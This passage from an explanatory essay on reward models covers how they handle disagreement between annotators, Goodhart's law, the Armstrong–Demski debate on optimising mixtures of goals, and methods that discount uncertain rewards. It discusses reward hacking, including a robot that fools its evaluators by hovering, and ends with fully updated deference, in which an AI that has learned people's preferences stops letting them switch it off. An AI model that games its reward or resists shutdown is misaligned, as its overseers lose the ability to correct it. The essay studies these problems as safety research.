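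Annotators can also say how much better one answer is. Developers have used such ordinal answers by adjusting the Bradley–Terry loss by hand, for instance by treating "significantly better" as a soft label of 0.95 and "slightly better" as 0.75. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that nothing justifies these particular numbers. They have the model learn a series of thresholds ζ along the scale of score differences. With s = r_A − r_B, the probability of an answer at or below level k is

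P(answer ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s).

The resulting models predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85 percent of the time. This helps to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one, but it doesn't help with the castle, because every pair shares the same thresholds. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the model predicts that a pair with s = 0 will get 24 percent "about equal", 20 percent "slightly better" for each side and 18 percent "significantly better" for each side. The best fit is s = 0 both when everyone calls the two options equal and when half the people strongly favour each, so the model predicts the same percentages in both cases.

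*Reward Lightning* (2026), which is about generating videos, adds ties to the Bradley–Terry model. The standard model often gave tied pairs sizeable score differences, and the new version moved these close to zero. In the usual form of this model, the probability of preferring A is

exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + k · exp(r_B)),

and whatever the two sides leave over is the probability of a tie. *Reward Lightning* sets k at 5, so two options with equal scores should tie two thirds of the time and win one sixth of the time each. This fits the parents who find both options equally good. No pair of scores can fit a 50–50 split without any ties.

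A tie is also ambiguous. In the scheme of Afsharrad and colleagues, the middle answer covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure which is better", so the distinction is lost before training begins. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) raises a similar problem. Statisticians developed models of ties for contests between well-matched players, where a tie is evidence that the players are nearly equal. In other data, the lack of a verdict may mean that nobody found the difference worth mentioning. Developers could offer "equally good", "I can't decide" and "I don't mind" as separate answers, though people would have to use them consistently.

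### A spread for each response

A reward model can also predict how much opinions of a response vary. The usual version goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s and assumes that opinions of A follow a normal distribution with mean r_A and standard deviation s_A. Then

P(A ≻ B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

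Suppose responses A and B both have a mean of 0, but opinions of A vary widely (a standard deviation of 3) while opinions of B hardly vary (0.5). Compared with each other, they split the vote evenly. Against a slightly worse response C, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, B wins 92 percent of the time and A only 63 percent. Bradley–Terry can't represent this, because an even split between A and B implies equal scores, and equal scores imply equal win rates against C. The variance model can represent A's wider spread, but the spread has to be learned from comparisons with other responses, because A and B would split the vote evenly whatever their spreads were.

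A normal distribution has a single peak, so it represents two opposed groups as a wide spread around an average that nobody holds. A model can avoid this by predicting how many people would give each score from 1 to 5, because that distribution can peak at both ends. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case of models that give each response a probability distribution.

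Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can predict which new pairs will divide people. In the table, accuracy is the share of choices predicted correctly. Detection is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen pair that divided people as more divisive than one they agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
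|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models were slightly worse than guessing at detecting divided pairs. The new variance model matched their accuracy and detected these pairs somewhat better than chance, though its score of 0.615 is still far from reliable. The model that predicted the whole distribution of scores was best at detection but slightly less accurate.

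The earlier variance method learned only from which response won, and this leaves the spread undetermined. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c, and the formula becomes

Φ( (c·r_A − c·r_B) / √(c²s_A² + c²s_B²) ).

The c cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. A has a 92 percent chance of winning if the means are 1 and 0 and the standard deviations are both 0.5, and the same chance if the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are both 5. Similarly, the smoker's record did not determine β.

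Zhang and colleagues' newer method avoids this problem by also using the strength of each preference. It counts a difference in reward below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Multiplying everything by ten would turn most slight preferences into significant ones, which would no longer fit the data. But the researchers chose these cutoffs by hand, and different cutoffs would have given a different spread.

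### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with judgements of single responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether it reaches a low standard τ₁ and whether it reaches a high standard τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching them, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Let the standards be −1 and 1. Suppose 84 percent of people think a response reaches the low standard and 16 percent think it reaches the high one. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the figures for another response are 69 and 31 percent, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. Most people find the first response middling, while more people find the second either good or bad. Fang and colleagues prove that two different standards always determine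 both the mean and the standard deviation, and their model recovered both in simulations with known values.

The real datasets contained no such labels, so the researchers generated them. One version used scores from an existing reward model called Skywork. In two others, language models made by DeepSeek rated each response for correctness, clarity and four other qualities. The standards were the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The researchers then trained models on four datasets with split votes and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair counts as correct. These are the percentages of correct answers for the smallest network, which has one billion parameters.

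| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | With anchors (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 55.6 to 67.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 72.7 to 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 70.0 to 71.6 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 70.3 to 71.7 |

The best anchored version scored highest on every dataset, but the only large gain was on MultiPref, where two of the other models did worse than guessing. The anchored versions with eight billion parameters scored 80.7 to 83.1 percent after training on MultiPref, while the best alternative scored 78.3 percent. After training on HelpSteer2, they scored 87.6 to 88.8 percent, while the best alternative scored 88.2 percent. On a second benchmark, built from people's preferences between chatbot answers, the best anchored version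 of the small network scored at most 1.2 points higher than the best alternative.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from modelling disagreement. The anchors contain information about quality that the other models did not receive. Skywork alone scored 93.1 percent on RewardBench, so a network trained on its labels may simply have learned from a better judge. The theory also assumes that an anchor label reflects the same variety of opinion as the votes, but each source gave a response a single score, which can't show how much people differ about it. The predicted means and spreads did become less strongly correlated, as they should if the model was learning two separate things.

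The data are also a poor test for cases like the castle. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side and discarded every evenly split pair, and the ten "annotators" in PersonalLLM are themselves reward models.

### Preferences that form a circle

None of these models can represent the flat-hunter who prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. D would need a higher score or mean than C, E a higher one than D, and C a higher one than E, which is impossible. If three people each cared about a different one of size, commute and closeness to nature, and nothing else, each of these preferences would win by two votes to one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores would be equal, so the model would predict 50 percent for every pair.

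A general preference model takes both options as input and directly predicts the probability that people prefer one to the other. It can therefore record 67 percent for each step of the circle, but it gives an agent no score to maximise, because every flat loses to another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) mentions one response, which treats alignment as a game between two players who each propose an option. In the flat-hunter's case, the solution is to choose each flat a third of the time. A general preference model still produces only one number per pair, so it predicts 0.5 for the 100 parents, whatever explains their votes.

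This flexibility may make the model easier to exploit. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compare two ways of learning from the same judgements. There are K responses, and n people judge every possible pair. In truth each response i has a reward r_i, and the probability of preferring i to j is ½ + r_i − r_j. A general estimator takes the share of votes for each pair on its own. A reward estimator first averages each response's results against all the others, and then subtracts one average from another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

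√( log(K(K−1)/δ) / 2n ) for the general estimator, and

√( 2(K−1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the reward estimator.

With 100 responses, ten judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, these limits are 0.78 and 0.13. The gap grows roughly with the square root of K, because the reward estimator scores each response using 99 comparisons, while the general one estimates each pair separately. The largest error matters because an agent that optimises against the model will tend to find it.

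Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic. It compares upper limits on the errors, and the actual errors could be much smaller. It also assumes that rewards exist. If people's preferences really form a circle, more data won't make a set of scores correct. And a neural network doesn't learn each pair separately, since what it learns from one affects its predictions for similar pairs. The argument shows that a general model may need many more judgements when scores would have been good enough.

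### Finding the camps

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two options can't determine which camps people belong to. Suppose the robot could leave the castle, move it to a tray or put it away. In one town, half the parents rank these options leave, tray, put away, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half rank them leave, put away, tray, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of options splits 50–50 in both towns, but everyone's second choice is the tray in the first town and putting the castle away in the second. Asking each parent to rank all three options would reveal the difference.

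Other researchers attribute disagreement to differences in reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the difference in rewards by a number for how rational the annotator is, which depends on characteristics such as the annotator's age or expertise. Only the product affects the choices, so they have to fix part of this number in advance. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each annotator a trust value, and a negative value reverses that person's votes. Reversing all the rewards and all the trust values together leaves every prediction unchanged, much like the mirror-image explanations of Armstrong and Mindermann. The researchers assume that most annotators are reliable in order to choose between the original and reversed versions.

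Reversing the votes of annotators with negative trust values makes sense if some annotators are saboteurs, but a person with unusual tastes would look the same. If three members of a family want a clear floor and a child consistently wants the toys left out, the child's trust value could become negative. The system would then count the child's votes as votes for a clear floor.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

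Suppose a robot estimates a 50 percent chance that the parents want the castle left alone. It may be sure that they have a firm view but not know which, or it may have asked 100 times and heard each answer 50 times. Asking the parents would settle the first case, but asking again would change almost nothing in the second. The probability alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

A reward model can measure its own uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring uncertainty in reward models, the most common method is to train several models that differ in their random starting points and see how far their scores disagree. Where data are plentiful, the scores should be similar even if people are divided. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses this measure and a separate one for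 disagreement between annotators to make an agent more cautious. Disagreement between models is a useful but imperfect sign of error, partly because the models can all be wrong in the same way. In the experiments of Formenti and colleagues, five preference models together matched a language model's verdicts on 92.0 percent of the comparisons where they disagreed least and 59.4 percent of those where they disagreed most.

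Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two quantities with a formula. Let p be the unknown split of opinion on an item and m the model's best estimate of it. With H for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is,

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

The first term on the right is the unpredictability that would remain if the split were known, and I is how much one more answer should reveal about the split. Lail tested this on 500 three-sided dice, whose biases a language model had to guess from verbal descriptions. As the system saw more rolls of each die, up to ten, the estimate of I fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the first term stayed close to its true value.

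Lail used I to decide which items to send for more labels, in a test on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. This removed 83 percent more error than choosing the items with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, so the test gives little evidence that the formula can identify unfamiliar items.

The two quantities are also hard to separate in image recognition. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a facial expression classifier has one score for ambiguous faces and another for unfamiliar images. The ambiguity score had a correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement, but the unfamiliarity score was also correlated with it, at 0.586.

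So a reward model can, to some extent, separate uncertainty about how people would answer from the spread of their answers. But fuzziness is only one source of that spread. In Lail's version for numerical ratings, the spread includes both differences between people and variation in one person's ratings of the same item. With one rating per person, researchers can't tell these apart. They would have to ask the same people again, as in the kidney study, and even then they couldn't separate slips from unsettled views.

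The spread can also contain uncertainty, because knowledge might remove a disagreement that more labels would not. Some of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined included an answer with a mistake. If half the annotators missed the mistake, a thousand more votes from similar people would confirm the 50–50 split, but pointing it out might end the disagreement. Where the request was unclear, clarification from the user could also end it. A dataset that recorded people's judgements before and after such explanations would give a model some evidence about which splits are really fuzzy.

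## Does modelling fuzziness prevent over-optimisation?

A reward model could record every settled, disputed and missing judgement correctly and still be wrong about situations nobody had judged. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring action tends to find actions whose scores are too high, which is how Goodhart's law leads to harm. Armstrong wanted to model fuzziness because he expected it to limit that harm.

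In the April post, Armstrong argued that an AI that treats "avoid X" as one example of what to avoid will also avoid similar things, as long as it accounts for the biases of whoever picked the example.

### The robot and the vases

Armstrong's robot has to cross a grid to reach a flag. It loses 1 point for each turn it takes, and at first nothing else affects its score, so it runs over whatever is in the way. The engineers then add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby. The robot goes round the baby and crushes some vases, which the engineers also valued but had not mentioned.

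In the next version, the grid contains six types of object whose value the robot doesn't know. The engineers label some examples, and the robot infers that people typically value about one object in six, at a tenth of the baby's value. Running over an unknown object therefore costs 10/6, or about 1.67 points, on average. The best route takes nine turns and crosses two objects, for an expected score of

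−9 − 10 · (2/6) ≈ −12.33.

A detour is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 1.67 turns for each object it avoids.

The engineers may underestimate the share of objects they value, because people are much better at saying "you shouldn't have crushed that" than at listing in advance what not to crush. Suppose that in hindsight they value one object in three, but their first estimate is one in twelve. They raise it to one in nine after the robot crushes too many things, then to one in six after hearing repeatedly that they underestimate, and stop there. The robot has learned that their corrections fall short, so it uses one in three. Crushing an unknown object now loses 3.33 points on average, which justifies a detour of two or three turns, and the robot crosses only one object. If it learned that people valued even more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route.

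The robot succeeds here because the engineers made a simple mistake: they had one proportion wrong, and their complaints showed in which direction. Armstrong mentions other possibilities, such as people who are content as long as one object of each type survives, or who value some objects only in pairs. A robot that can represent only a proportion would never learn either preference. It would need a model with room for doubts that nobody has expressed yet, and Armstrong left open whether some human doubts would not fit any such model.

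The robot also knows that the objects might be worth protecting and has no reason to think people want them crushed. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* explains why this matters by writing the true goal as U = V + E, where V is the proxy (the measure the AI has) and E is its error. If every possible error is as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel on average, and the AI maximises V as if it had no doubts. In the grid, a robot that thought people were as likely to want an object crushed as kept would drive straight over it.

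Doubt therefore helps only if the AI knows something about how its goal is likely to be wrong. Armstrong suggested that people usually know at least that pushing the proxy to its limit is worse than some default behaviour. For example, a factory that counts straight pieces of metal instead of nails will end up with a lot of metal and few nails. A commenter replied that an AI with only this information would find some other extreme plan that the information didn't cover.

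### Demski's objections

Demski's reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, starts from the intuition that if a nearly right goal becomes dangerous under strong optimisation, a weighted mixture of such goals should too, because the mixture is also only nearly right. The mixture may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski saw no reason why it wouldn't eventually fail just as badly. A mixture only weakly discourages plans that are terrible for one goal, because moderate gains on many others can make up for the loss.

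How much a mixture helps depends on why the proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, occurs when a proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The action with the highest score then probably has a score raised substantially by noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an action that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. Every inexact proxy has this problem, but a Bayesian AI, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, can correct for it, in this example by halving the score's distance from the average.

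This correction sometimes changes which action is best. The *AISC team report*, from a group at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, simulated actions whose scores contained different amounts of noise. A moderately high score suggested that an action was good, but an extremely high one mostly meant that its score was noisy and its expected true value was close to the average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general pattern in which strong optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as large errors become more common relative to the variation in the goal.

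Demski's second objection is that the AI won't have the right probabilities, which would let it avoid the extreme scores. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realisability, meaning that one of the AI's hypotheses is true. Without it, the AI might keep rating options above 0.99 even after repeatedly seeing that such options are worth about 0.5. Demski wanted a guarantee that the AI would correct errors like this, and Bayesian updating alone doesn't give one. The camp's group similarly concluded that an AI's mistaken beliefs about its goal are themselves a proxy, so optimising for them recreates the over-optimisation problem at the level of beliefs.

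Even a guarantee of this kind would not help with extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads to circumstances where nobody has compared the proxy with the goal, so there are no past mistakes to learn from. The problem is proxies that are accurate in ordinary circumstances but badly wrong elsewhere. A proxy that is never wrong by more than ε is fairly harmless, because maximising it loses at most 2ε, which happens when the AI underrates the best option by ε and overrates the one it picks by ε.

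Demski next supposed that the true goal is among the hypotheses and has a substantial weight. The AI can still abandon it. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4, the other goals together have 0.6, and all scores run from 0 to 1. One plan scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others, for a weighted total of 0.6. Another scores 1 on the true goal and 0.3 on the others, for a total of 0.58. The AI picks the first plan. The weight only sets the rate at which the AI trades the true goal against the others, so it doesn't guarantee that goal 40 percent of the resources.

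Only a weight above one half on the true goal rules this out. A perfect plan for that goal then scores more than 0.5, and a worthless one scores less. Demski called this a first-pass, worst-case analysis. Plausible hypotheses probably agree about a lot, so a plan that satisfies most of them will usually serve the true goal to some extent.

The last objection concerns adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent exploits the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Good strategies against an opponent often involve chance. Demski favoured quantilisation, in which an AI ranks the actions that an ordinary, unambitious agent might take and picks at random from, say, the best 10 percent. The AI is then at most ten times as likely as the ordinary agent to take any given action. If the ordinary agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing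 a disastrous action, the AI's chance is at most 1 in 1,000.

An AI that is surer of its goal can safely choose from a smaller percentage of top-ranked actions. This suggested to Demski that a good model of the AI's uncertainty justifies limited, but never unlimited, optimisation.

### Armstrong's replies

In the comments, Armstrong agreed that the true goal has to be among the AI's hypotheses. His research agenda would ensure this by defining the goal as whatever a specified procedure constructs from a person's preferences, given some normative assumptions. The AI's hypotheses would then need to include everything the procedure could produce.

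This matters especially for fuzzy preferences. Demski doubted that people have a true utility function, and if a question about someone's preferences has no settled answer, no hypothesis can contain the true answer. Armstrong's procedure supplies an answer, but people may not like it. He had said in the April thread that an AI that draws boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds is constructing its own concepts, and that no Bayesian framework describes this well.

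Armstrong's second reply was that people only need to construct a goal under which a problem will count as a problem once it arises. They don't have to foresee every future problem.

The third reply was that the threshold of one half applies only if the value of the true goal rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing one key ingredient would be catastrophic, the AI has much more reason to protect it. In the example above, if abandoning the true goal scored −10 instead of 0, the first plan's total would drop to −3.4 and the AI would choose the second. Armstrong therefore expected the best fuzzy goal to resemble a smooth minimum of everything people might care about.

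Demski accepted that some extra assumption was needed but was reluctant to make one about resources. He thought it more promising that the candidates all generalise from the same data, which makes it hard to fail one completely while satisfying the rest. He doubted that this was enough, though. Armstrong wrote that he and Demski seemed to agree that such information could reduce Goodhart effects, and that it was unclear whether it could eliminate them.

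### Paperclips or staples

One commenter thought that a mixture of measures should work fairly well against causal Goodhart, in which acting on a measure breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher who changes students' grades makes them useless as a measure of learning. The commenter imagined an AI that mistakes endorphins for happiness and fills the universe with drugged rats. If the AI also gave weight to a second measure of happiness, it would prefer outcomes that raise both, as real happiness tends to.

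Demski replied with the example of an AI that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. This uncertainty gives it no reason to make some of each. Suppose a coil of wire yields 100 paperclips or 100 staples. Making only paperclips produces 50 useful objects on average, and so does splitting the wire evenly. The AI might design an object that works as both, but this is better only if the coil yields more than 50 of them. Otherwise the AI loses nothing on average by making only paperclips or only staples.

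The commenter accepted the example but thought mistakes about causes were different. An action that produces real happiness should raise every reasonable measure of it, while tampering with one measure usually raises only that one. This is plausible when several measures track the same thing, but it helps less with the castle, because "leave it" and "clear it" are not two measures of one underlying wish.

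Another commenter expected the AI to check with a person before carrying out a plan that was very bad under even one plausible goal. Demski agreed that the AI would investigate, but only up to a point, since it wouldn't use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of what people prefer. Some hypotheses would remain that no available evidence could separate, and the AI would then optimise a mixture of those. It might well find strange plans, unlike anything people had judged, whose very high scores under most of the hypotheses outweighed their low scores under the rest.

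A fuzzy preference puts the AI in this position from the start.

Demski mentioned one rule that never abandons a goal completely. Instead of adding the scores, the AI multiplies them, using each weight as an exponent:

u₁^w₁ · u₂^w₂ · …

With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the plan that scores 0 on the true goal now gets 0 overall, and the other plan gets 0.3^0.6, or about 0.49. Demski expected this rule to have its own problems. One is that a plan gets 0 overall if it scores 0 under any hypothesis, even a mistaken one, and whether it scores 0 depends on where somebody has put the zero on each scale.

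### A robot with two squares

Armstrong later argued that committing to one goal isn't always a mistake. He imagined a robot between two squares. Each turn it can stay where it is or move one square. One of the squares is worth 1 point for each turn the robot spends there, and the other is worth nothing. The robot gives a 50.1 percent chance that the left square is the valuable one and a 49.9 percent chance that the right one is, and it can't find out more. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever.

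A difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right square irrelevant, which looks like a typical Goodhart failure. Yet even someone who cares only about the right square would choose the same rule for the robot if they had to choose before learning which square would come out ahead, because moving back and forth wastes turns in the middle. Armstrong concluded that people fear such outcomes because they know something about their values that the example leaves out.

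One thing they know is that more of the same is usually worth less and less. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there pays only

1 / (log n + 1).

With natural logarithms, this is 0.30 points after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. The robot also needs to discount later rewards slightly, or it would have no best plan. With these changes, it keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as it gives each a nonzero probability. If it stays on the left, a turn there eventually earns so few points that the other square becomes more attractive.

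The robot may still wait a very long time before crossing, however. If the right square had a probability of 1 percent and its first turn paid 1 point, a robot that began on the left would have no reason to cross until 0.99/(log n + 1) fell below 0.01, which takes more than 10^42 turns. Mildly diminishing returns therefore do very little to protect a goal that the AI considers improbable, although they do protect one that is nearly as likely as its rival.

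Armstrong thought people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects if four conditions hold:

- The AI maximises a weighted mixture of the candidate goals, and not just the most likely one.
- The ideal goal is among the candidates, and nothing lowers its probability unfairly.
- The engineers have put all the candidates on comparable scales. Otherwise the AI will favour whichever goals are easy to satisfy and not too unlikely.
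- If the ideal goal has diminishing returns, the AI's version of it has them too.

He considered the second condition the hardest to meet. What people want is probably complicated, and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations, so the ideal goal may start with a low probability or be missing altogether.

The third condition can also undo some of the protection that steep losses provide. If the true goal runs from −10 to 1 and the engineers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, the plan that abandons it again scores 0.6 and beats the alternative, which scores 0.58. Steep losses still favour a compromise if one is available, because an outcome that used to score 0 on the true goal now scores 0.91.

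Armstrong illustrated this with extra squares. A square worth 0.7 points under the left hypothesis and 0.5 under the right averages about 0.60, more than the 0.501 for the left square, so the robot settles on the new square. But a square worth 1.5 points under the left hypothesis and −0.1 under the right averages about 0.70, so the robot chooses it even though it is harmful under one of the two candidate goals. A compromise is often possible when goals only compete for resources, but may not be when they are directly opposed.

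### A value that no candidate mentions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine what happens when a proxy leaves something out. In the model, a state of the world has several features, each feature requires resources, and the proxy depends on only some of the features. Maximising the proxy then drives every other feature to its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to improve a feature included in the proxy.

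In one example, the true value is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising a proxy that counts only happiness brings x to about 4.25 and y to 0, so the true value is about 4.25. That is worse than a starting world where x and y are both 3, which has a true value of 6, but slightly better than one where both are 2, which has a true value of 4. Neth therefore asks whether the present world contains enough of some feature the proxy omits that losing it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever the gains elsewhere. If it does, maximising the proxy must eventually do harm.

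To see what a mixture achieves in the same example, suppose the AI gives some weight to the true goal and the rest to the proxy that counts only happiness.

| Weight on the true goal | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 5% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

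Including the true goal helps a lot, even with a weight well below one half, because each further unit of happiness requires a larger sacrifice than the last. But a weight under 1/19, or about 5 percent, has no effect. And if every goal in the mixture leaves out beauty, so does the mixture, whatever the weights. Neth similarly argues that using several proxies at once doesn't fully solve the problem if nobody can measure the missing feature.

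An AI can also go wrong by misunderstanding people. In a comment on Armstrong's April post, Charlie Steiner warned that an AI which infers people's doubts using a single model of human behaviour may follow that model even when it leads to disaster. For instance, the robot in the grid learns how many objects people value from their complaints. If people get tired of complaining and the robot's model doesn't account for tiredness, it will conclude that they value fewer objects than it thought, and crush more of them.

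Several formal results suggest limiting the optimisation itself. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study how optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point lowers performance on the true objective, and Neth cites their suggestion to stop early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser causes a catastrophe unless people specify its goal with an astronomical amount of information. If its capabilities are limited enough, however, even a roughly specified goal can improve on the present. It is difficult to know where to stop, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe among the field's most important open problems.

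### Discounting disputed rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests a way to make an agent act on its doubts. The agent estimates the value of an action several times and takes the average μ. It also measures how far its own estimates differ (σ_m) and how far the annotators' ratings differ (σ_h). With the settings used in the experiments, it then ranks actions by

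μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h).

In the simplest test, a simulated agent crosses a six-by-six grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. A trap along the way appears to be worth 4 points but is harmful. Three simulated annotators rate the agent's actions. One is reliable, one finds the trap mildly appealing, and one rates it erratically.

| Agent | Visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Measures both kinds of doubt but ignores them when acting | 13.5 |
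| Discounts only for the annotators' disagreement | 9 |
| Discounts only for its own conflicting estimates | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 (±1) |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the agent used it to choose actions. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, discounting for uncertainty reduced visits to the traps from about 4,290 to 274, or by 93.6 percent.

An agent can avoid the trap without completing the task. On the small grid, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and reached neither the trap nor the goal would also get −4.0. The return the agent observed was 9.1, which seems more consistent with reaching the goal, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures. It also gives two very different visit counts for the discounting agent on the large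 grid, 274 and 10, both for the last 100 rounds of training.

The larger problem is that the method assumes rewards are most misleading where doubt is greatest, and the simulation made this true by putting the disagreement exactly where the trap was. Real disagreement often has nothing to do with a trap. Suppose parents rate leaving the castle at 5 on average, with a spread of 3, and all rate dusting a shelf at 2. If the robot has no doubts of its own, the castle's score falls to 1.25 and the robot dusts the shelf. That may be sensible caution, but on a busy evening it could also lead the robot to avoid every decision the family cares about.

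The formula also goes wrong with negative values, because dividing a negative number by a number greater than 1 brings it closer to zero. Suppose half the annotators rate crushing a vase at −20 and the other half at 0. The average is −10 and the spread is 10, so the discounted score is −10/11, or about −0.9, which makes crushing the vase look almost harmless. In Armstrong's grid, where every penalty is negative, this robot would be more likely to run over the disputed objects. The paper proves that its filter behaves sensibly only for actions with positive estimated values.

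Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that avoids this. If r is the uncertain reward and E stands for the average over its possible values, the AI uses

−τ · log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where τ is a positive number. A very large τ gives the ordinary average and a very small one gives the worst case. In between, the rule roughly subtracts a penalty that grows with the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining several reward models are special or approximate cases of it. With τ at 5, the vase gets about −16.6, so disagreement now makes crushing it look worse than average.

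Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reward model instead. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, they treat annotations as noisy and try to remove biases such as a preference for long answers. They report substantially less over-optimisation, but their method helps only where the disputed ratings are errors.

Methods that lower a score because of doubt work only when there is some doubt. A hundred evaluators watching the hovering robot hand from the front would probably all have thought it had grasped the object, and several reward models trained on their ratings would have agreed. The spread between the models' scores would have been close to zero, so a penalty based on it would not have stopped the robot from hovering.

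## Whether the fuzziness should ever be settled, and by whom

When every evaluator and every reward model makes the same mistake, the last safeguard is a person who notices and stops the AI, which works only if the AI lets them. An AI that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them, because their wish to stop it is evidence about its goal. But this reason can disappear as the AI learns.

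### Deference that runs out

Researchers study this with assistance games, models in which a person and a robot share one utility function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an earlier result that the robot's best action in these games depends on how uncertain it is about the person's utility and how rational the person is.

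Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Carrying it out is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also announce the plan and give the person a chance to switch it off. If the person does so only when the plan is bad, announcing it is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2. More generally, if U is the plan's unknown value and E stands for the average over the possibilities,

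E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of letting a rational person decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone, so the robot never does worse by letting such a person decide. But once it knows whether U is positive, it does no better either, and even a small chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason for the robot to decide alone.

This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post by Scott Alexander, explains it with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People trying to shut it down point out that they know their favourite colour and it doesn't, so by its own standards it should leave the universe to them. The AI asks what the colour is, they tell it, and it has no further reason to listen. An AI that expects to learn the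 answer later also has a reason to resist being switched off now.

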